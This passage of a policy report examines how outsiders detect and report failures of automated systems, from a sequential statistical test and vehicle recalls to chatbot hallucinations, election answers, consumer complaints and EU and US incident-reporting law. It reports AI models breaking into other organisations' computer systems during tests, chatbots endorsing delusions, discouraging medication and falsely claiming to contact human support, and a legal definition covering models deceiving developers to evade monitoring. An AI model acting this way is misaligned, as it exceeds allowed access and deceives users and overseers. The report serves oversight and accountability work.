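An official who receives reports one at a time has to decide when there are enough to act on. Running an ordinary statistical test after every report is a poor solution, because each run adds another chance of a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that allows for continuous checking, for identifying groups of people who file an unexpectedly large share of the reports.

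The official has to know each group's share of the system's users, and chooses a factor, β, for how much over-representation among reports would be worrying. The null hypothesis is that a group's share of reports is less than β times its share of users, and the alternative is that it is more.

One version of the test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. For example, if a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test checks whether the group files more than 20% of the reports. The official starts with an imaginary stake of $1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9.

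If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the group files fewer, the stake tends to shrink. If it files 40%, the stake typically reaches $100 after about 65 reports.

When the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches $100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the official checks. An official who watches ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm can therefore raise the alarm at $100. In general, the threshold is the number of groups divided by that acceptable chance. Each multiplier is 1 + λ(x − βμ), where μ is the group's share of users and x is 1 for a report from the group and 0 for any other. The example fixes λ, the size of the bet, at 0.5, but the real test adjusts it after each report.

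An alarm is evidence that the group is over-represented among the reports, but its members may simply report more readily. To conclude that they suffer more harm, the official has to assume a limit on how much more readily they report. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average, an alarm with β at 1.75 means that the group's risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

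Dai and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The test might have identified the higher risk to young men sooner than researchers did, but only once doctors had raised the suspicion of myocarditis.

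The second trial used real mortgage applications from 2019 at three large US lenders, with simulated complaints from people who had been refused. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. The table shows the average number of complaints before the betting version raised its first alarm, among 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

| β | Applicants with low debts complain most | Everyone refused complains | Applicants with high debts complain most |
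|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups flagged first were on average 1.65 to 1.98 times as likely as the whole population to suffer this harm, so the alarms generally pointed to real disparities. Alarms came sooner when complaints matched the harm less closely, but the groups flagged were then usually less severely affected. In the slowest case, one of the 100 trials had still produced no alarm after 40,000 complaints.

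San Francisco's fire department had 55 reports in August 2023. With so few reports, the test could detect a disparity as large as the one in the vaccine data, but probably not one like those in the mortgage data. The test also can't detect a failure that affects everyone equally, since no group would be over-represented.

The groups need not be demographic. If cars with a new software release drive 30% of the miles but account for 60% of the complaints, the same calculation could flag the release. The reports would have to include the software version, which they often lack.

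### From individual reports to action

The later position paper by Dai and colleagues on aggregated individual reporting describes an organisation that could run such a test. People report their own experiences with one named system, and the organisation combines the reports over time and decides beforehand what result would lead to action. A hospital that collects its clinicians' notes on errors by an AI scribe, which drafts records of appointments, could fit this description. If the notes showed that the scribe often got medication schedules wrong, the hospital could warn its staff and ask the developer to fix the problem. Public databases of AI incidents do not fit the description, because they collect news about many systems.

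Outsiders have had mixed results with similar projects. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Mozilla found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led it to change its algorithm. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and led to legislation.

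These projects are also hard to sustain. Many depend on grants, and UberCheats, an extension praised for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. A monitoring project that closes after two years can't detect a problem that a later update brings back.

### False alarms

In March 2004 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether electronic throttles were making some Toyota and Lexus cars accelerate by themselves. After widespread publicity, the agency received many more complaints, including some about models that had no electronic throttle. It interviewed drivers and inspected cars but found no fault in the throttles. Four petitions followed between 2005 and 2009, all citing the high number of complaints as evidence. Each brought more publicity and complaints. A later study with NASA found no electronic cause for the incidents in which the throttle opened wide.

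In 2007, by contrast, five complaints were enough for NHTSA to open an investigation that led to a recall. In all five, the driver had pressed the accelerator deliberately, and the car had kept accelerating after they released it. This unusual sequence gave investigators something specific to look for, and they found that a loose rubber floor mat could trap the pedal. The hundreds of complaints about electronic throttles mostly described cars surging at low speed, often while parking, which a driver pressing the wrong pedal could also cause.

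Misleading reports can cause problems even when investigators eventually dismiss them. The agency interviewed hundreds of drivers about the throttle petitions while its defects office had other complaints to handle. A hospital could harm patients if it switched off a useful sepsis alarm after a cluster of misleading reports.

### Malicious and machine-written reports

People can also file false reports deliberately. Dai and colleagues compare this danger to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews. The limit on false alarms covers only those that arise by chance, so it doesn't protect against a coordinated campaign. In the invented betting example, 14 consecutive fake reports from the group would raise the alarm, because 1.4 to the 14th power is about 111.

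AI has made complaints easier to write. UK public bodies are struggling with the volume, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. A complaint written with a chatbot may be genuine, and the help may matter most to people who find official forms difficult. But the effort of writing a letter used to discourage trivial complaints. If hundreds of people submit similar text, an official also can't easily tell how many of them had the experience it describes.

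An office can estimate how many of its reports are genuine by checking a random sample. For example, if it investigated 100 out of 5,000 reports and confirmed 60, about 3,000 would probably be genuine, with a plausible range of roughly 2,500 to 3,500. The estimate depends on the office being able to tell which sampled reports are genuine, which is easier if each report has a time, a place and a video or dispatch number that the office can compare with the developer's logs.

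Some measures against abuse may also discourage genuine complaints. The CFPB changed its complaint process in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). According to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, the agency said in August that it would also stop publishing the text of complaints, and consumer advocates expect this to make patterns of misconduct harder for the public to see. Outside researchers will then be unable to search the text for shared details like the one that led investigators to Toyota's floor mats.

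### Conditions for reliable detection

Seven conditions make it more likely that outsiders will detect a failure correctly and that someone will fix it. For each condition, the table gives one case where it held and one where it was missing.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct view of the event | Cameras on Austin's buses filmed cars passing the stop arms | Drivers could not see that Tesla's software had failed to notice its own obstructed cameras |
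| Automatic record | Michigan's hospital records included patients who got no sepsis alert | San Francisco's fire crews had to fill in a form for each incident |
| Attribution | A Wisconsin trooper traced an air bag failure to the position of the key | Austin's videos could not distinguish a software fault from a remote assistant's mistake |
| Denominator | Michigan's researchers knew the total number of hospital stays | San Francisco did not know how often robotaxis met its fire engines |
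| Independence from the developer | Michigan's researchers used their own definition of sepsis | A study of unreported gunfire in Washington, DC, relied on ShotSpotter's data |
| A recipient able to act | California's DMV could restrict Waymo's permit | Austin's school district could do little more than issue $300 tickets |
| Feedback after a report or repair | Austin's cameras kept recording after Waymo's update | Clinicians who reported faulty catheters got only written acknowledgments from the FDA |

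Not every claim requires all seven. The phone video from Atlanta was enough to show that a Waymo could drive around a stopped school bus, without a count of the times Waymo's cars had stopped properly. A claim that one company's cars do this more often than another's would need a denominator for each company. To judge a repair, an observer needs records made the same way before and after it.

An outsider who tries to stay independent by refusing to use the developer's logs may never find the cause of a failure. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation in Austin is better arranged, because Waymo takes part but the federal agency decides what the evidence means.

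A good report can still fail to prevent harm if nobody acts on it in time. In August 2009, people died when a Lexus that a dealer had lent to a customer crashed near San Diego. NHTSA concluded that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. Another customer had driven the same car three days earlier and complained that the mat had trapped the pedal, but the wrong mat was still in the car when it crashed. The crash convinced the agency that Toyota's 2007 mat recall and warnings to drivers were not enough. Toyota then recalled 3.8 million vehicles to replace or reshape the pedals.

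## What outsiders have reported about chatbots and other general-purpose AI

Chatbots sometimes generate false statements that look like facts, which researchers call hallucinations. Courts have become good at catching one form, citations of cases that never existed. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Outsiders have much weaker evidence about harm in private conversations, where nobody else is checking.

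### Why courts catch invented cases

Lawyers have a good reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, because finding a fake one hurts the opponent's side. Judges and their clerks may check them too. Looking up a case takes minutes, and people seldom dispute whether it exists, whereas hospitals and Epic disagreed about what counted as sepsis. Each court filing also carries the name of the person who submitted it, and the judge can punish that person.

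In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings by a California attorney. The judge barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the opposing lawyers' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out many false citations because it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It misses citations that nobody checked and cases that ended before a judge wrote about the problem. It is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to search. A British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October 2026, including suspected as well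 as confirmed ones. The gap between the American and British totals is weak evidence that American lawyers are more careless.

The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some recent rulings may not have reached the database yet, so the latest drop could be smaller than it looks.

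Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers who have read about the penalties may also be checking their work more carefully. Lawyers' use of AI probably grew during 2026, so a drop in use is unlikely to explain a real decline.

Courts may be worse at catching subtler errors, because a citation of a real case that doesn't support the argument takes longer to expose than an invented one. Legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the rate at 17% to 33%. Those tests are now old, but they produced a rate, which Charlotin's count can't do because it has no denominator. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

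Developers knew that their models hallucinated long before most of these rulings, but the rulings showed how often hallucinations get past the people who are supposed to check. Most offenders had used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But a judge mainly needs to know whether the lawyer checked the citations, not which version of a model produced them, so a developer may learn little from the ruling that it could use to fix the model.

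### Tests of chatbots' answers about voting

When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, there is no one on an opposing side to point out the mistake. Researchers can find such errors by asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers with the official rules.

Forum AI, a company led by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. So more than half of the election answers seem to have failed without containing a factual error, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about bias.

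According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The request for data is reasonable because, without the exact questions and answers, a developer can't tell whether its model used outdated information or the testers applied a standard the developer disagrees with.

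ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six leading models, points out that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. This makes them a hard subject for a national test. Local election officials are better placed to recognise a wrong answer, and some took part in a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which a majority of the testers rated about half of the responses inaccurate. The models have changed a great deal since then, so that result is no guide to their accuracy now.

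A chatbot can reduce the harm from its errors by sending voters to an official source. CyberScoop reported on a study in which researchers considered a link to a state election website the most important measure of an answer's usefulness. The chatbots provided such a link less than 40% of the time.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, studied chatbots before German state elections in 2024. In *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, it reported that its work had substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. It could do much less with other chatbots because it couldn't get the data.

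OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT had information on deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles the information with state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes this as part of the company's continuing election work, and it is unclear whether the outside tests influenced the change.

### Consumers' complaints and a psychiatrist's patients

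The Federal Trade Commission received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly the year to mid-2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The US vehicle safety regulator receives that many in about half a day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, although many lived outside the United States and would have had little reason to complain to an American agency.

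Some complaints concerned cancelled subscriptions or fake ChatGPT websites. Others described physical harm, including a dog that became sick after its owner followed feeding advice and a person who burned their skin following instructions for cleaning a washing machine. The most serious alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions. A mother in Utah reported that it was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. According to another complaint, a user in Virginia had stayed awake for more than 24 hours, fearing assassination, after weeks of conversations about murder plots and surveillance.

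Gizmodo could not verify any of these accounts because the FTC had removed the identifying details. OpenAI could check some of them fairly easily. A user in Washington State gave the date of a conversation, its length (57 minutes), the number of exchanges and the name of the model. Another user said ChatGPT had claimed to be contacting human support staff every hour, when nobody had contacted them. OpenAI could check the conversation log to confirm that ChatGPT made this claim, then test whether the current version still makes it.

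Other complaints rely on weak evidence. One person reported that ChatGPT "admitted it was programmed to deceive users". A model can generate such a confession because the conversation led towards it, so the confession is not reliable evidence of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. Investigators have to separate what the user experienced from the chatbot's statements about itself.

The complaints Gizmodo published date from February to July 2025, so the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew that spring can't explain all of them. OpenAI acknowledged in August that AI can feel more responsive and personal than earlier technologies, especially to people in distress, and said it was working with experts on the problem. By then the company knew of the general risk, though it may not have known about these conversations.

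FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a larger set of about 200 complaints, including some about Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. Some people complained about xAI when they meant unrelated cryptocurrency services. Others were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, which it had made less sycophantic a few months earlier. One person wrote that a psychiatrist had seen a patient improve while using GPT-4o, and had to adjust the patient's medication after OpenAI removed it. If that account is accurate, withdrawing a model that harms some users can harm others, and a developer needs to know how many users are in each group.

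Doctors can examine a patient and interview the family, which the FTC doesn't do. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the psychiatrist Sakata described patients whose psychosis involved AI. In some cases, relatives said the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before losing touch with reality. Sakata listed other triggers for psychosis, including drugs, trauma, lack of sleep and conditions such as schizophrenia.

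These cases don't establish that chatbots cause psychosis. If 20 in every 100,000 people developed psychosis each year whether or not they used a chatbot (an invented figure), 140,000 of 700 million ChatGPT users would develop it each year. Doctors would then see many users with psychosis even if ChatGPT had no effect. The order of events can also mislead, because someone who is already becoming ill may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night.

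A chatbot could worsen a person's psychosis without having caused it, and a transcript that shows the chatbot endorsing a delusion or discouraging medication is evidence of a fault either way. To estimate how much harm chatbots do this way, researchers would need to compare similar people who used them more and less.

The FTC stores complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which it shares with other law enforcement agencies and uses to decide what to investigate. It doesn't respond to each complaint. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It is unclear whether the complaints contributed to the decision to issue the subpoenas. With a subpoena, the agency can obtain internal records that people filing complaints can't see.

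### AI models that entered other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing or training had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The affected company was the first to notice in OpenAI's case, while Anthropic was the first to notice in its own.

| Model | Date | Who noticed the intrusion first |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased OpenAI models | Reported in mid-July 2026 | Hugging Face, the affected company |
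| Claude models, at three organisations | April to July 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security incident in mid-July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been investigating internally and asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, but the two companies had to compare what they knew to identify the models behind it.

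Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and had found three intrusions by the next day. Anthropic says it told the affected organisations on 27 July, and it told the public three days later. Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither the company nor the organisations detected the intrusions when they happened. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

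The first search missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic was better placed than the affected organisations to find these intrusions because it had a complete record of what its models had done. But it held the record of the January case for about seven months before anyone noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, itself an affected company, helped to expose intrusions that other organisations had missed, because its detection prompted OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review. Austin's school district similarly already had the evidence in its bus footage, and the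 Atlanta video gave people a reason to search it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in Anthropic's four cases an evaluation partner had connected the models through a misconfiguration.

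Anthropic's intrusions all happened during tests, and it was free to search the transcripts it had kept. They are weaker evidence of how well a developer would detect an intrusion by a customer's AI agent, because the customer might hold some of the records and privacy commitments might limit what the developer's staff could read. But the models ran without the monitoring Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, which might have caught the behaviour sooner.

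### Incident databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, which both rely heavily on news coverage, make it easier to find examples of a particular failure. But a count of their entries can mislead even when every entry describes something real.

The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarize news events and explain why each one counts as an incident or a hazard. It has two entries on Anthropic's first three intrusions, so someone counting entries would count those intrusions twice. The first entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, is dated 30 July 2026. The second, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is dated 1 September and followed further news about the company's response.

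The monitor also treats outside test results as incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), describes a study in which the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave people false or misleading information before Brazil's 2026 elections. The entry's AI-written summary states as fact that the chatbots violated electoral laws, which is for Brazil's courts to decide. The monitor has two entries for a single break-in, but this may be its only entry for a failure that reached many voters.

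News coverage can miss a failure if nobody tells a journalist about it. The public learned about the complaints to the FTC because Gizmodo and FedScoop requested the documents. Charlotin avoids much of this problem by searching for court rulings directly. His database covers only one kind of failure, but it now has more cases than the 1,460 incidents of all kinds that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the AI Incident Database.

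### Why these failures are harder to trace than a car's

A chatbot's conversation may have no witness except the user, who may not recognise that anything is wrong, whereas other people can see a robotaxi drive around a school bus and identify it by its number plate. The mother in Utah learned what ChatGPT was telling her son while he was using it on her computer. Users may also delete evidence. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted making a joke about sexually assaulting a child during a conversation about the death of the user's son. The user kept screenshots but was so disturbed that they immediately deleted all their conversations and the app.

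Developers can change or replace the model behind a chatbot while people are relying on it. In one complaint that FedScoop obtained, a person who had used GPT-4o for work in mental health recovery said they could no longer reproduce the results after GPT-5 replaced it. Outsiders can't run an old version of a chatbot unless the developer keeps it available, whereas investigators can bring a car with the old software back to the same intersection.

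The same question can also produce different answers on the same day. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers studying election information found that answers can vary from one user to another, though they considered it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If a chatbot gives a wrong deadline one time in ten, an engineer who asks the question once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct answer, and would have to ask it 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing the error. A developer that can't reproduce an error therefore has weak grounds for dismissing the complaint, unless it has checked the log of the original conversation.

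Sometimes it isn't clear which company to tell. In the 2024 election test, Meta's Llama 2 model wrongly claimed that Californians could vote by text message. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public wouldn't use it for such questions. But the Las Vegas Sun pointed out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe ran on it. Meta's objection was still partly valid, because the testers had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A voter who got the false answer from Poe would have had to know that Meta made the model to report the error to Meta.

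When pupils make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of their classmates, a school may hear about an image from the victim or a parent and report it to the police. The image shows who was harmed but usually not which app made it, and that app may run on another company's model. The model's developer could remain unaware of the case even if the school and the police respond well.

Harm from a chatbot can also appear long after the conversation, in a place unconnected with AI. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI platforms answer voters' questions, warns that wrong information could lead a voter to miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. The official who rejects the application has a record of the mistake but no reason to suspect a chatbot. Election offices could ask people who make such mistakes where they got their information,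 and keep a copy of the chatbot's answer if the voter still has it.

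## Laws and proposals for reporting failures of general-purpose AI

Election offices and hospitals that learn of a chatbot's mistake can keep a copy of the answer, but they also need somewhere to report it. Suppose a hospital doctor asks a chatbot how to prescribe methotrexate for arthritis, and it recommends a daily dose. Patients should take the drug once a week, and daily doses can kill them. A pharmacist notices the error in time and saves the conversation. Several laws in Europe and the United States cover reports about AI, but few would require anyone to investigate a report of this error.

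### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Many of the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act and AI in products that need outside safety approval, as many medical devices do. Software sold to advise doctors on doses would probably be high-risk, but a general chatbot probably would not be, even if doctors ask it about doses.

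A hospital that builds its own dosing tool from a general chatbot could take on the developer's legal duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the original developer to tell the new one about known failures and give it technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

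A hospital using a high-risk system will have to tell the developer immediately about a serious incident, and then the distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the hospital has reason to think the system could endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must report the risk and stop using the system. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

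The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system ..." certain harms, including death and serious harm to health. The pharmacist prevented any harm, so the methotrexate error would not count as a serious incident, but it could still be a risk that the hospital has to report. Serious incidents may be hard to tell apart from such risks because many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, as DLA Piper (2025) notes.

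The European Union's *Article 73* requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A quick fix like the one Tesla reportedly made in Joppa could otherwise hide the fault from investigators.

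Even a death from a wrong dose might not fall under these deadlines. If the dosing software is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's separate rules for devices cover reports of injuries.

Most of the duties on high-risk systems have also not started. The 2026 amendments postponed them, as the table shows.

| Duty or right | Who has it | Applies from |
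|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | System developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Report risks and incidents involving high-risk systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Complain about a breach of the Act | Anyone | 2 August 2026 |

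Developers probably have little or nothing to report under the second row until the later dates in the third row, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until then.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems exempt any system already on the market when they take effect, until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys a dosing tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under the Act to report its mistakes.

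### Complaints to European regulators

The pharmacist can complain before 2028. Anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, which must take the complaint into account in its work, according to EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*. But the pharmacist has evidence of a wrong answer, which is not necessarily a breach. Few of the Act's rules apply to a general chatbot that isn't high-risk, and none of those forbids mistakes about medicine outright.

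The hospital would also have to find the right regulator. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. If the chatbot and the model come from different companies, or if the product is a medical device, the complaint generally goes to a national authority. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed no contact point for 19 of the 27 member states, eight months after the deadline for appointing authorities.

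People who complain to the AI Office have to give their names. They receive a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The office doesn't promise to tell them what it found.

If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach and asks the AI Office to examine the case, the office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or explaining why it won't. The hospital might therefore do better to persuade its national authority to make the request.

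Once the AI Office takes up a case, it can order a company to preserve data, explain its system and give investigators access to it. Companies that don't comply with a formal order can face penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. With similar powers, NHTSA might not have had to wait while Tesla checked 300 records a day.

### Reports to the developer of the model

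The Act sets different duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate them and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

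A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Signatories agree to look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them. They must send regulators a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025). The Commission's form for these reports asks for the information the code requires, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

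This is probably the hospital's best route in Europe today, because the report goes to the developer, which can correct the model. But the developer also decides whether the case is serious enough to pass on, and a near miss like the methotrexate error probably isn't.

The hospital can't use the AI Office's complaints tool to challenge that decision, because the tool excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Under those rules, only companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about its developer (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). They must complain under their own names, and the developer can see the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after the case closes (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). A small medical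 software company may hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from developers and the public. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

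Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

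A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot's dosing advice killed 60 patients, the deaths would probably not qualify, because bad medical advice isn't on the list.

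The pharmacist could submit a report anyway, but would have to explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Even the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 might not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. No injuries or billion-dollar losses are known, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases. Hugging Face detected one of the break-ins but might not have been able to report it under that definition.

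New York's RAISE Act gives large developers less time to report safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, they must do so within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act mainly targets severe dangers such as mass casualties and loss of control, so it is also unlikely to cover a wrong dose.

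### Federal law and pre-emption

As of May 2026 there was no equivalent federal law. The hospital could complain to the Federal Trade Commission or send the FDA a voluntary report. But the FDA may have no authority over a general chatbot whose developer doesn't sell it for medical use.

Federal action could also remove the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but that December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

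The order did not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since a president can't repeal state laws. A national standard could help hospitals if it came with a single place to report failures. SB 53 already allows California to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict. If Congress or the courts removed the state rules and nothing replaced them, California would lose a reporting channel that is narrow but open to the public.

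### What the proposals ask of a hospital

Researchers have proposed broader systems that differ mainly in how much work they leave to the person reporting. The Stanford policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, 2025) recommends collecting reports of harm from deployed AI, as regulators already do for medicines. A hospital would describe what happened, and government could look for patterns. Hospital staff would need little technical knowledge to report, but the reports would have the same weaknesses as the FDA's device reports unless they identified the software version and someone knew how much people used it.

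In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) model their proposals on how security researchers disclose software vulnerabilities. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every company it may affect. People could report a flaw before it harmed anyone, so the methotrexate error would qualify. The centre would be especially useful if several chatbots made the same mistake.

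Their approach suits flaws that someone can reproduce. A pharmacist can paste the question into the chatbot again, but a family can't easily recreate weeks of conversation that seemed to worsen a relative's delusions. A busy hospital may also be unable to test the system as a security researcher would, so it should be able to submit the saved conversation and leave the testing to the centre.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim examine nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They set out the choices in designing such a system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what follows a report. They don't recommend one design for every purpose.

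The choice of whether to require harm matters most to the pharmacist. The EU's definition of a serious incident and most of California's categories require that harm has already occurred, which makes sense for a compulsory report with a short deadline. A voluntary channel can also accept near misses, because nobody faces a penalty for leaving one out. A hospital probably needs both a short list of events it must report and an easy way to report the rest.

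The organisations that Dai and colleagues propose, which would collect reports about one named system, could receive both kinds.

### Two ways to protect people who report

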